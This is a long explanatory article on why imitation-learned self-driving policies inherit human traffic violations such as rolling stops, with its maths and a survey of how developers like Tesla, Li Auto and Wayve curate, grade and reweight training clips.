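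The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which fits this explanation, although three networks is a small sample.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced chess with invented facts, which let them control the mistakes. Each simulated expert knew a set fraction of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. A language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts, each right 20% of the time, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. The correct answer can be the most common one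 at 20% because the wrong answers are spread over many possibilities. Full stops can likewise be the most common behavior at 24% if the rolls are spread over enough speeds.

Abreu and colleagues note that voting does not help when people share a misconception, as real people often do. Rolling through a stop sign is closer to a shared misconception than to a blunder, as accidentally running a red light is. Drivers roll for the same reason (nobody is coming) and at similar speeds, so voting preserves the habit. The chess games also contain no violations, since the website rejects illegal moves, so the experiment is about playing better within the rules, not obeying them.

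A model can also outperform the people it learns from if those who are good at a task supply more of the examples. Abreu and colleagues tested this by making experts write more often about what they knew. There is little reason to expect this imbalance in ordinary driving footage, because careful drivers don't come to more stop signs than careless ones. A developer would have to create it by giving careful drivers' clips more weight in training.

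Software may identify careful drivers less reliably when there are few of them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method, tested outside driving, that estimates how expert each demonstrator is. Its errors stayed below 0.004 when demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When every demonstrator was between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to around 0.1, about as large as the expertise itself, and the method tended to label poor demonstrations as good. A second stage of training corrected most of those labels.

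### Mistakes that no driver taught

A cloned policy also breaks rules in ways that the drivers it copied did not. The best-known reason is *compounding error*, in which one small mistake makes the next more likely. The resulting drift shows up in closed-loop tests.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the damage grows with the square of the length of the task. The reasoning is short. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar situations, and suppose that in the worst case it never recovers after its first error. An error at step $t$ then spoils all the remaining steps up to $T$, and the expected number of bad steps is at most roughly

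$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

Kieto's network makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. With an error rate of one in 100,000, isolated errors would affect about 0.012 steps per minute. In the worst case, compounding would raise this to about 7. Most driving errors are recoverable, so the actual number would probably be lower.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, corrected the usual reading of this result by showing that, with the log penalty given above, the growth need not be quadratic if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the policy applies the same rule at every step. If demonstrators vary, as drivers at a stop sign clearly do, the growth can still be quadratic unless mistakes are easy enough to recover from. The theory also assumes that the network can represent the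 drivers' behaviour exactly, which is false when the drivers saw things that its cameras did not.

These bounds measure how much worse the policy does than the people it copies. Foster and colleagues state that the demonstrator need not be good. A policy that rolled through stop signs exactly as often as the drivers it copied would have no compounding error, but it would still break the law.

#### Braking because the brake light is on

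Another source of error is *causal confusion*, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that is visible to the camera and comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so a network can learn to brake when it is on and largely ignore the pedestrian ahead. When that network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for the pedestrian.

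De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's observations. In Pong, for instance, the extra information made the network better at predicting held-out demonstrations but worse at playing. They also reprinted results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the network the car's recent path improved its predictions, but average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5 and average interventions from 1.3 to 2.9. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable. Still, the results show why a good open-loop score can be misleading.

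Wen and colleagues studied a common special case they call the copycat problem. Suppose a car waits at a red light for many steps, then the light turns green and the driver accelerates. A policy that repeats its previous action gets every step right except one, so it scores very well on the recording, but it would never leave the light when driving. In six simulated robot tasks, Wen and colleagues found that the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict from their past actions than the demonstrators' actions were from theirs, and that the more repetitive policies tended to perform worse. Some simulated robots never started moving.

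At a stop sign, the copycat problem could easily be mistaken for a bad habit learned from human drivers. A car that keeps doing what it was just doing will be slow to brake, and an observer may see a rolling stop like a human driver's. But the same fault should also make the car slow to set off again after it does stop, which an inherited rolling stop would not. Checking both how the car brakes and how it sets off is an easy way to tell the two problems apart.

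A policy that has correctly learned why its drivers stop is also easily mistaken for a causally confused one. If people stop mainly for crossing cars and hardly at all for the sign, a network that stops only for crossing cars has learned the real cause of their stopping. Better causal reasoning would then make the imitation more accurate without making the car more lawful.

#### Results from ChauffeurNet to 2026

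Similar symptoms appeared early in large-scale driving research, when ChauffeurNet, a driving network that Bansal and colleagues at Waymo described in 2018, received the car's past motion. According to de Haan and colleagues, its developers responded by randomly hiding, during training, inputs that could reveal past actions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and found that imitation could do well in easy situations that the footage covered thoroughly. In the hardest situations, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38%. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to direct a network's attention, still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

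Some cloned policies drive well despite compounding error. Kieto's network learned from only about 3.3 hours of simulated driving, and Kieto reports that it then drove for hours on both familiar and new routes without a collision. However, the car was alone on the road, and Kieto observed these drives without measuring them systematically. The demonstrations came from the simulator's autopilot, and the brake was in use in 2% of the training examples. When braking is this rare, a network can fit nearly all of its footage very well and still handle the few seconds before a stop sign badly.

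With real recordings and more difficult scenes, cloned policies fall clearly short of their drivers. On the NAVSIM benchmark, which plays each plan forward in simulation, Shang and colleagues list overall scores of 83.0 to 83.8 for three camera-based planners trained on human paths, and 94.8 for the human drivers. The human drivers scored a perfect 100 for staying on the drivable area, and the planners scored about 92. This is unusually clear evidence of a driving failure, because the planners left the drivable area in scenes where the human drivers did not.

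A model can also learn errors when information is missing from the recordings. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording vehicle. The log then contains a stop with no visible reason, and a model that copies it may learn to brake for nothing. This is a particular risk when a developer trains a model to copy the other cars in view. Wang and colleagues tested models that control all the simulated traffic in a scene, and the two basic models had collision rates of 4.7% and 5.5% and traffic-violation rates of 3.5% and 3.9%.

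Those violation rates do not show how much the models copied from people, which would require the same measurement on the recorded drivers. Wang and colleagues also added an evaluator that scores possible actions with the whole scene in view, and it cut traffic violations by 33.2%. The evaluator learned partly from labels for rule compliance, so it would have suppressed copied violations as well. The reduction therefore does not show that missing information caused a third of the violations.

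In the CARLA simulator, by contrast, a driving model called TF++ fails mostly by colliding and much less often by running red lights or stop signs, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). CARLA models of this type usually learn from a program that follows the rules, so they have few violations to copy. The result fits the idea that models copy violations from their demonstrations, but it can't prove it, because there is no version of TF++ trained on careless drivers to compare it with.

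### How to recognise an inherited habit

If a policy has inherited a habit, it should commit the violation in the same circumstances as people do. The rate of violations should follow the rate in the demonstrations, and the behavior should change when the demonstrations change.

Matching circumstances are the easiest evidence to check but the weakest, because a policy can develop a bad habit without copying people. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy with no human driving data. Simulated cars drove on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and learned by trial and reward to reach their destinations and avoid collisions. They got no reward for stopping at stop signs, partly because the map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. In CARLA, the policy then committed many stop-sign violations.

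Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the car had to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. So the policy ignored stop signs mostly when nobody was coming, as people do, even though it had never copied a person. Any policy that is rewarded for making progress and penalized for crashing has a reason to drive this way.

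They also tested whether the policy was responding to the markings at all. They built 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which two cars would collide unless one gave way, then repeated them with the stop lines hidden from the policy. Hiding the lines changed which car gave way in only one scene. A developer could run a similar test on a cloned policy by erasing the stop sign from the video. If the car still slows to 4 mph, it is responding to the junction. If it drives through at full speed, the sign affects it, and the rolling stop is more likely to be a copied response to stop signs.

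Features of human driving that serve no obvious purpose are better evidence of copying. A policy that inherited British drivers' habits should speed on 20 mph roads but rarely on single carriageways where the national speed limit applies, even when the road is straight and empty. A policy that speeds only because it shortens the trip should speed on those roads too. Training separate copies of the same network on footage from two countries, then comparing them on identical simulated roads, would give even stronger evidence.

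#### Comparing rates

To check the rate, a researcher has to measure the policy and its demonstrators in the same way. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which ranks simulated traffic by how closely it resembles recorded traffic, makes a similar comparison for red lights. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the 2025 edition added red-light running to the realism score, with a weight of 5%. However, red-light running is a poor test of majority habits, and most policies that always take the most likely action should do it less than people do.

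The effect of a higher share of full stops in the training data depends on how the policy chooses its actions. If it samples, the car's share of full stops should rise in step with the share in the data. If it is trained with squared error, the car should roll more and more slowly but not stop. If it takes the most likely action, nothing should change until full stops become the largest group, when the car should start stopping every time. A researcher who expects a straight-line relationship could therefore miss an inherited habit.

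Sorting violations by what the human did in the same scene also helps distinguish copied habits from driving failures. If a cloned policy runs a red light where the recorded driver stopped, the cause is more likely a driving failure, though the policy may be applying a habit it learned from other drivers.

#### Changing the demonstrations

The strongest test is to change the training video and keep everything else the same. This also distinguishes an inherited habit from a deliberate setting, because a speed offset written into the code would remain after the video changed.

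Research on driving style suggests that policies reflect the data they learn from. *MAVERIC* (2023) adjusted a policy to mimic individual participants, and it drove significantly more like each person than deliberately aggressive or cautious versions did. The aggressive version drove faster and changed lanes more often. Speed and lane changes are matters of style, and the experiment did not count traffic violations.

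*PersonaDrive* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed, which would vary the proportion of violations in a mixed training set. Fifteen people drove 55 routes in a driving simulator connected to CARLA, following instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively. For aggressive driving, they were told to tailgate, cut off merging vehicles and go as fast as possible without crashing. Their average speed was 9.8 mph when driving conservatively, 13.2 mph when driving neutrally and 17.5 mph when driving aggressively. Researchers can therefore get both careful and careless demonstrations from the same people on the same roads by changing the instructions. But the study compared driving styles and did not vary the proportion of violations.

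A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that varied the share of violating demonstrations and measured how often the trained driving policy committed the violation. Companies may have run such tests privately, but this leaves a gap in the public evidence for inherited habits. The mathematics clearly predicts the copying, and Tesla's rolling stop in Palo Alto fits that prediction. However, the behaviour of a policy that never copied anyone also fits it.

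The experiment would not be hard to run on a small scale. A researcher could record full stops and rolling stops at the same simulated junctions, then train identical networks on mixtures with 0.5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% full stops. Each network would drive through new junctions in a closed-loop test, with and without crossing traffic and with the sign visible or erased. Training several copies of each network would show how much of the difference between mixtures was due to chance. Kieto's full training run took 1.64 hours, so training one network of that size per mixture would take about eight hours. A network that small may not behave like a commercial one, but a result at any size would be better evidence than a comparison between Tesla's car and its drivers.

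## Choosing which drivers and clips to imitate

A cloned policy reproduces the mix of driving in its training set, so the most direct way to remove a bad habit is to change the mix. Developers curate the data by choosing which clips the cars upload, grading them, favoring some drivers, balancing the kinds of situations, and giving some clips more weight.

Each of these steps amounts to multiplying an example by a weight $w(o,a)$, where $o$ is what the policy observes and $a$ is what the driver did. A discarded clip has a weight of zero. If $p(a \mid o)$ is the share of drivers who chose each action, the ideal cloned policy becomes

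$$p_w(a \mid o) = \frac{w(o,a)\,p(a \mid o)}{\sum_{a'} w(o,a')\,p(a' \mid o)}$$

Curating clips removes a habit only if each clip's weight depends on what the driver did. Weighting by situation alone doesn't change the share of drivers who show the habit in that situation. For example, a developer who doubles the number of stop-sign clips may get a network that handles stop signs more consistently, but the car will roll through them just as often if the drivers in the new clips do.

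### Which clips the cars upload

By early 2023, almost two million Teslas were collecting billions of video frames a day, according to the passage of Isaacson's biography that Greenspun quotes. The version 12 project had analysed 10 million frames, a tiny fraction of what the cars collected in a day.

The car itself can choose clips. codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* describes a Tesla patent by Andrej Karpathy, the company's former senior director of AI. As the car's neural network processes camera images, a small extra program, the trigger classifier, scores the network's intermediate results for signs of whatever the engineers are looking for. The car uploads the clip if the score is high enough. Karpathy has said the aim is to catch rare scenarios, because networks typically struggle with them.

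Searching for rare scenes is a good way to fix driving failures, but rolling stops at empty junctions are very ordinary. The search will miss them unless an engineer specifically looks for stop signs.

Developers also collect clips in which the driver took over from the software. Lang Xianpeng, who runs driving research at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes the company's process in an interview published by KrASIA, *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. When a driver takes over, the car automatically sends back the data. A simulator generates similar scenes, and engineers can also search the existing database for similar clips to add to training. The new model must then correct the original error and pass a wider set of test scenes before release.

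Tesla has used takeovers to decide where to send test drivers. A former employee told The Information that drivers in San Francisco's Sunset District often took control from FSD, which hesitated when turning left on two-way streets. Tesla responded by sending dozens of test drivers to the neighbourhood and rapidly updating the software in their cars.

Takeovers are a biased signal, though, because drivers intervene when they dislike what the car is doing. Someone who usually rolls through stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car does the same, and may well press the accelerator when it stops fully. Training on corrections from such drivers could strengthen the system's habit of rolling through.

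Paid operators can follow stricter instructions. An interview in Datagen's *Solving Autonomous Driving at Scale* distinguishes recordings of expert drivers from "on-policy" data, in which the model drives and an operator takes over as soon as it makes a mistake. The British company Wayve says it used safety drivers' interventions in its first technical demonstration, in which a car learned to follow a lane by reinforcement learning (Wayve, 2019). Whether these corrections discourage rolling stops depends on whether the operator is told to treat a rolling stop as a mistake.

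### Tesla's graders and the five-star driver

Tesla trained its network on videos of customers' driving that human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, had graded highly. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". When Isaacson asked whether the network would merely drive as well as the average person, Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, said it would not, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". The team found that the network didn't work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and that it became very good after about 1.5 million.

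A five-star rating is mainly a passenger's judgement of a ride. Passengers notice harsh braking and long hesitation, but few would take away a star for a slow roll across an empty junction. A grader could therefore follow Musk's instruction and still approve most rolling stops.

The car rolled through a stop sign during Musk's live-streamed drive in August 2023, after Tesla had introduced this grading. According to Kothari, Musk also said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Tesla had recalled an earlier version of the software in 2022 over a rolling-stop feature. Kothari doesn't explain what "artificially" meant, but Tesla may have added clips of full stops, given such clips more weight or made examples in simulation. Either this extra training had not reached the car in the video, or it was too weak to overcome the rest of the data.

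Musk added that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. That is probably true of skill, but graders who insist on skilled driving can still accept clips in which the driver breaks traffic law.

#### How accurate the graders must be

Suppose the graders did look for full stops. Take 100,000 clips of cars approaching stop signs, and use the 0.5% rate that Elluswamy gave during the same drive. Only 500 clips show a full stop, and 99,500 show a roll. A careful grader passes 99% of the full stops and wrongly passes 2% of the rolls:

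$$\frac{0.99 \times 500}{0.99 \times 500 + 0.02 \times 99{,}500} = \frac{495}{2{,}485} \approx 19.9\%$$

So four in five of the approved clips would still show a rolling stop. The grader rarely makes errors, but rolling stops are so common that the ones it approves by mistake outnumber the full stops. A policy trained on these clips that always takes the most likely action would roll through every stop sign, and one that samples its actions would stop fully at about a fifth of them.

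Adding a second grader with the same accuracy would raise the share to about 92%, but only if the two graders' errors were independent. In practice, both graders are likely to misjudge a clip in which the car creeps over the line at 1 mph.

Time pressure makes such errors more likely. Tesla used software to set how long annotators should spend on each clip, and those who consistently took longer risked a poor performance review, according to the Business Insider report quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* (2024). A single batch could also include clips from several countries, so annotators had to keep track of different road rules.

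For stop signs, however, a developer doesn't need human graders. Fleet cars record their own speed, so a short program can find the approaches where the car stopped completely, with an error rate far below 2%. There are also plenty of examples. If two million cars each passed one stop sign a day, and only 0.5% of them stopped fully, they would still supply 10,000 full stops daily. The program would also have to check for crossing traffic, because a clip of a car waiting for a truck teaches the network to stop for trucks. The developer needs full stops at empty junctions, which are presumably rarer.

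A company with Tesla's fleet could therefore have collected plenty of lawful stops. If its cars kept rolling through stops, the reason probably had more to do with how much weight the company gave those clips than with difficulty finding them.

### What the annotators said

In September 2024, Business Insider reported on interviews with 17 current and former members of Tesla's annotation team, which worked in Buffalo, Palo Alto and Draper, Utah. Seven said that Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of road rules. An unspecified number said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, which meant they would not train the system to obey them. A former worker called it "a driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was for the car to drive as a human would, not like "a robot that's just following the rules".

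The footage came from customers who had agreed to share it and from Tesla's test drivers, according to *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system*. That article and InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarise the Business Insider report, and neither mentions a reply from Tesla.

Accounts from seven people are enough to take the relaxed attitude seriously, but how the instruction about signs affected the cars is much less clear. Much of the work was marking lane lines, kerbs and signs so that a perception network could learn to detect them. If annotators left out "No Turn on Red" signs, that network would not learn to detect them, but an end-to-end policy could still learn from drivers who waited at such signs. Choosing clips of drivers who turned illegally would have a much more direct effect, but the workers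 did not say that Tesla did this.

Signs of this kind often apply only at certain hours or to certain lanes, so the team might simply have put them off as too complicated. The former worker's remark suggests a deliberate setting instead, but it is one person's guess at the managers' reasons. Annotators also could not easily judge the whole programme, since Tesla employees see only the clips assigned to them, according to Reuters (2026).

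### Selecting drivers

A developer can find good drivers and use most of their driving, instead of grading clips one at a time. Li Auto is unusually open about doing this. Lang told KrASIA that only 3% of the company's 800,000 owners, about 24,000 people, qualified. Their driving, together with good data the company had collected earlier, supplied millions of clips. Each clip is a few seconds long and includes the camera images and the driver's use of throttle and brake. *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla* (Chai, 2024) reports the same figure, also from Lang, who called the selected owners "experienced drivers".

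Li Auto's own teams defined a good driver by subjectively evaluating how cars performed. Lang said the standard excluded even highly skilled drivers if they often accelerated or braked sharply, steered suddenly or triggered automatic emergency braking. He did not mention stop signs, speed limits or any other traffic law.

A driver who rolls through a stop sign at 4 mph brakes less and pulls away more gently than one who stops. A standard based on smoothness therefore gives no reason to reject the first driver and may slightly favour them.

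#### When good drivers have the same habit

Selecting skilled drivers can raise the share of full stops at stop signs in the training clips at most to the rate among those drivers. Suppose 24% of approaches in the general population end in a full stop, as roadside observers found in Connecticut, and the selected drivers reach 40%. Most of the clips would still show a rolling stop, and a policy that takes the most likely action would still roll every time. If the general rate is 0.5%, drivers who stop fully four times as often still do so at only 2% of signs.

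Tesla's figure could also mean that one driver in 200 always stops fully. In that case, Li Auto's 800,000 owners would include about 4,000 such drivers. Even if the company found them all, they would make up only a sixth of the 24,000 it selected. The other 20,000 would not always stop fully, though they could be excellent drivers by every other measure.

A driver who is careful in some ways may not be careful in others. Drivers who leave a long gap, brake early and check their mirrors don't necessarily stop at an empty junction, because failing to stop there usually causes no harm. Selecting drivers by their crash records would have the same weakness. Selection works best for behaviour that varies a lot between drivers, such as tailgating, and worst for a habit that nearly everyone has.

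#### Golden Manual driving

A developer can avoid this problem by hiring people and telling them how to drive. In its dossier for European regulators, Tesla describes "Golden Manual" data, which trained operators collect by driving the car themselves. Tesla uses these recordings to train the end-to-end model. They cover 1,953,566 miles, counted separately from the 993,940 miles of FSD testing.

The largest national totals are 201,507 miles in Germany, 182,600 in the United Kingdom and 159,764 in France. The published figures for eight countries add up to about 909,000 miles, so more than half of the driving was elsewhere. About 48% of all the miles were on highways and 13% on minor local roads.

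Two million miles is enough to influence how the car drives, even though customers drive far more. Tesla owners in Europe drove about 8.9 billion miles by hand in 2025 in cars with active safety features, over 4,500 times as much. At an average of 40 mph, two million miles would take about 49,000 hours and fill nearly six million 30-second clips, several times the 1.5 million at which Tesla's early network became very good. Much of this would be uneventful highway driving, and current networks probably need more.

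The programme is probably the best remedy for inherited habits among the curation methods Tesla has described, since an employer can require a full stop every time. But Tesla calls the data "high-quality" without specifying how operators must treat stop signs or speed limits. Operators who simply drive smoothly and naturally would bring their own habits.

Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, with a safety driver who was supposed to take over to prevent any danger or traffic violation. FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (92.9%), the second-lowest pass rate among 24 kinds of test, just above avoiding bus lanes. Tesla doesn't break down the 191 failures, so some may have been missed signs or failures to yield rather than rolling stops. The result also doesn't show what the Golden Manual data contributed, because there is no comparison with a network trained without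 it.

#### Wayve and comma.ai

Wayve's experience suggests that a modest amount of local driving data can change a policy considerably. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve adapted its British-trained system to American roads with 500 hours of data collected over eight weeks. The system learned American signs and traffic laws, including right turns on red, and performed nearly as well as it had in Britain.

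This is encouraging for a developer who wants to correct a habit with a small, carefully recorded set. But 500 hours of ordinary American driving might also be enough to teach a car to roll through American stop signs, depending largely on who was driving. Wayve has since bought Quality Match, a German company of about 20 data-checking specialists, and made its chief executive, Daniel Kondermann, director of data, according to TechIntelPro's *Wayve acquires Quality Match to boost AI driving data quality, safety*. Better checking catches wrong labels and corrupted recordings, but a correctly labelled rolling stop would pass unless Wayve also checks whether the driving was lawful.

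The American company comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, labels its footage automatically because it considers human labelling impossible to scale. The labels include the car's position, the lane lines and lane changes. They describe the drive accurately but don't show whether the person drove well. Users also unintentionally filter the footage. They usually switch openpilot off when the steering starts to oscillate, so the recordings contain few examples of oscillation. Developers may need to seek out such cases.

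### Balancing situations

Highway cruising fills hours of footage, while an unusual junction may appear for only a few seconds. Developers therefore include more unusual scenes than random sampling would produce. Karpathy describes the aim as datasets that are "large, diverse and clean".

Tesla also seems to have favoured certain people's routes. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had been improving its software for the places where Musk and well-known FSD influencers drove. Business Insider had spoken to over a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymously, according to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self Driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024). Clips from Musk's cars received meticulous scrutiny, and data from other high-profile drivers got "VIP" treatment. Four employees said they were instructed to put these drivers' problems first.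 One worker said that Musk was "seeing the software at its best" and that the work "felt dishonest". The two articles that cover both Business Insider reports, one of them from InsideEVs, mention no reply from Tesla to this one either.

Favouring Musk's routes would mostly reduce driving failures, by helping the car with the lane markings and awkward turns on those roads. It would not by itself teach the car to break the law. But it makes influencers' videos less useful as evidence, because the same software may drive worse for a customer in another town than on a route that Tesla's staff have studied closely.

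The effect on inherited habits would depend on what annotators did with the clips. If they treated a rolling stop by Musk's car as a fault and added examples of full stops there, the car could drive more lawfully on his routes than elsewhere. If they corrected only what people complained about, a rolling stop that drew no complaints would remain.

### Giving lawful clips more weight

A developer can keep the rolling stops and simply count each full stop more heavily. To give full stops 95% of the total weight, starting from 0.5% of the clips, each must count $w$ times as much as a roll:

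$$\frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w + 0.995} = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.995}{0.005} = 3{,}781$$

A policy that always takes the most likely action needs a much smaller weight, because full stops only have to make up half the total weight, which they do at $w = 199$. A policy that samples its actions would need $w = 3{,}781$ to stop at 95% of signs. At that weight, a policy trained with squared error would still creep through at about 0.2 mph if the rolls are at 4 mph.

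These numbers depend heavily on Tesla's figure. The table repeats the calculations with the 24% rate from Connecticut, using the same grader.

| | 0.5% full stops | 24% full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that pass the grader, out of 100,000 | 2,485 | 25,280 |
| Full stops among those clips | 19.9% | 94.0% |
| Rolls the grader may pass if full stops are to reach 95% | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 61 |
| Weight per full stop needed to reach 95% without grading | 3,781 | 60 |

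Ordinary grading nearly solves the problem at 24%, and the weights are manageable, but at 0.5% the developer needs either almost perfect grading or very large weights.

Giving a few clips very large weights reduces the effective size of the sample, which is commonly calculated as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. With 500 full stops at a weight of 3,781 and 99,500 rolls at a weight of 1, the effective size is about 554. The developer has 100,000 clips, but the network learns its behaviour at stop signs almost entirely from 500 of them. If many of those 500 were filmed in the rain or behind a bus, the network may associate stopping with rain or buses. A larger fleet reduces this risk by supplying more full stops, which is an advantage for Tesla.

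Weighting also can't make up for bad labels. Suppose the developer gives the large weight to every clip that the 99%-accurate grader marked as a full stop. Those clips include 495 full stops and 1,990 rolls, all weighted equally, so full stops can't exceed 19.9% of the total weight, however large the weight on each clip.

### Research on imperfect demonstrations

Researchers in robotics have studied how to learn from flawed examples for years, but they mostly have a different kind of flaw in mind. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, assume that errors are random and fairly rare, as when a sensor glitches or a motor jitters. Their method works in stages:

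1. Two networks learn to compress and reconstruct the recordings, one for the robot's observations and one for its actions.
2. A program checks how crowded the area around each compressed example is. An example in a sparser area than its neighbours is suspicious.
3. The less suspicious half counts as clean and the other half as noisy.
4. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data, train on the clean half and then repair the noisy half, for instance by replacing a doubtful action with one that suits the observation.
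5. The policy trains on the clean and repaired examples together.

The method beat existing ones on every task Chen and colleagues tried, including robot arms, robotic hands and simulated walking. Repairing examples also keeps information that a simple filter would throw away.

Chen and colleagues' method could easily make a majority habit worse, because it assumes that at least half of the data is normal. If drivers rolled through a stop sign 995 times out of 1,000 and the method looked only at these approaches, it would probably mark the five full stops as noise and "repair" them into rolls. This is less certain in a complete driving dataset, because the method checks observations and actions separately, and a speed of zero is common at red lights and in queues.

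Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, has the same weakness. It trains a policy, weights each example by how strongly that policy predicted it, and trains again. In an idealised version, the share of full stops falls from 24% to 9% after one round of reweighting and to 3% after two. This works very well for removing isolated blunders, but at a stop sign it nearly eliminates the examples of drivers obeying the law.

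#### Using a small trusted set

Other methods start with examples that people have already judged. In confidence weighting, annotators score a small set of examples, and a model uses those scores to estimate how good the rest are. Chen and colleagues object that such annotated sets are usually hard to collect. That is a fair objection for robotics in general, but sets for stop signs are easy to collect because annotators can judge a clip mostly from the car's speed record.

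A related approach trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell trusted examples from ordinary ones, and gives more weight to clips that resemble the trusted set. The ideal weight for each action is its share in the trusted set divided by its share in the ordinary set. If trained operators stop fully 95% of the time and customers 0.5% of the time, the ideal weight is 190 for a full stop and about 0.05 for a roll. A full stop then gets about 3,781 times the weight of a roll, and the discriminator arrives at this without anyone specifying it.

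A developer with something like Golden Manual data could do this, but would have to stop the discriminator from relying on irrelevant differences. For example, if operators drove mostly new cars in Germany during the day, customers' daytime clips from Germany would also get more weight, whether or not the drivers stopped.

"Confidence" can also mean how certain a system is about what the driver did. *Uncertainty Guided Never Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, 2024) trains a policy on web video, which doesn't include a record of the driver's actions. Several networks estimate the path the car took, and the method filters out or corrects estimates that seem unreliable. A clearly visible rolling stop would therefore get a high confidence score.

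Another option is to estimate each driver's skill, but the method in *Imitating the Imperfect* became unreliable when none of the demonstrators was very good. A method that measures skill by agreement with other drivers would work even less well for stop signs, because the rare driver who stops would get the lowest skill rating.

#### Tracing a behaviour to its clips

If a car does something wrong, a developer may want to know which training clips caused it. The exact test is to remove a clip, retrain the network and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for millions of clips would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result. A common method calculates how the network's weights would change to make the unwanted action more likely, then how they would change to fit a particular training clip. If the two changes are similar, the clip probably encouraged the behaviour.

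Tracing a behaviour back to training clips works best when only a few clips are responsible. If a car always swerves at one junction because of three recordings of a temporary roadworks layout, the developer can find and delete them. A common habit comes from too many clips for this to work. With 995 rolling stops and 5 full stops, deleting one rolling stop raises the share of full stops from 0.5% to 0.5005%, and a developer would have to delete 990 before the two were equally common. Tracing would still help to separate the causes of a violation. If the clips with the most influence on a rolling stop are other rolling stops at signs, the habit is probably inherited. If they show cars driving through junctions that have no sign, the network may not be recognising the sign.

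### What discarding clips costs

A strict filter can remove the scenes that a car most needs to learn from. If a situation appears in one clip in a million, a collection of 100 million clips has about 100 examples, and keeping a random 3% leaves about three. Li Auto's filter may lose more than a random one would, because it favors smooth drivers. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child is driving well, even though the recording looks rough. Lang's standard excludes people who often brake sharply, so a single emergency wouldn't exclude a driver. But drivers who rarely meet emergencies will supply few examples of them.

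Tesla says it trains FSD on edge cases and critical situations that most drivers may never encounter. These clips are harder to grade, because a driver who brakes skilfully to avoid a crash may have caused the danger by speeding a few seconds earlier. A single grade for a 30-second clip can't reflect both the good braking and the speeding. Grading shorter segments would help, because a developer could then train on the emergency braking and exclude the speeding that led to it.

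Correcting a clip can also be better than discarding it. In a clip of a rolling stop, the footage of the road, the sign and the approach is usable, and only the last few metres of driving are wrong. A developer could replace the recorded speed with one that falls to zero at the line. The images would also need adjusting, because the cameras never recorded the scene from a stationary car. This is relatively simple at an empty junction, where hardly anything in view moves. With pedestrians or traffic around, a simulator would have to generate their movements for the extra seconds.

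### Who decides what good driving is

The companies mostly set the standards themselves. Musk told Tesla's graders which drivers to look for, and Li Auto's teams wrote their own definition. Outsiders can see the companies' general descriptions but not the grading instructions, so they can't check how graders are told to treat a rolling stop or a driver who keeps up with fast traffic.

Which clips get filtered out depends as much on a company's priorities as on how it defines bad driving. Former Tesla labellers told Reuters in 2026 that engineers and managers treated speeding as a low priority, according to The Next Web (2026). A company that considers most speeding harmless will spend little effort on filtering it out, even if its graders would recognise it immediately.

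According to Musk, Tesla added the stop-sign training because regulators insisted on it. This created a separate requirement for stop signs but did not change the general standard graders used to approve clips. Judging every clip by traffic law would have its own problems, since drivers sometimes have a good reason to break a rule.

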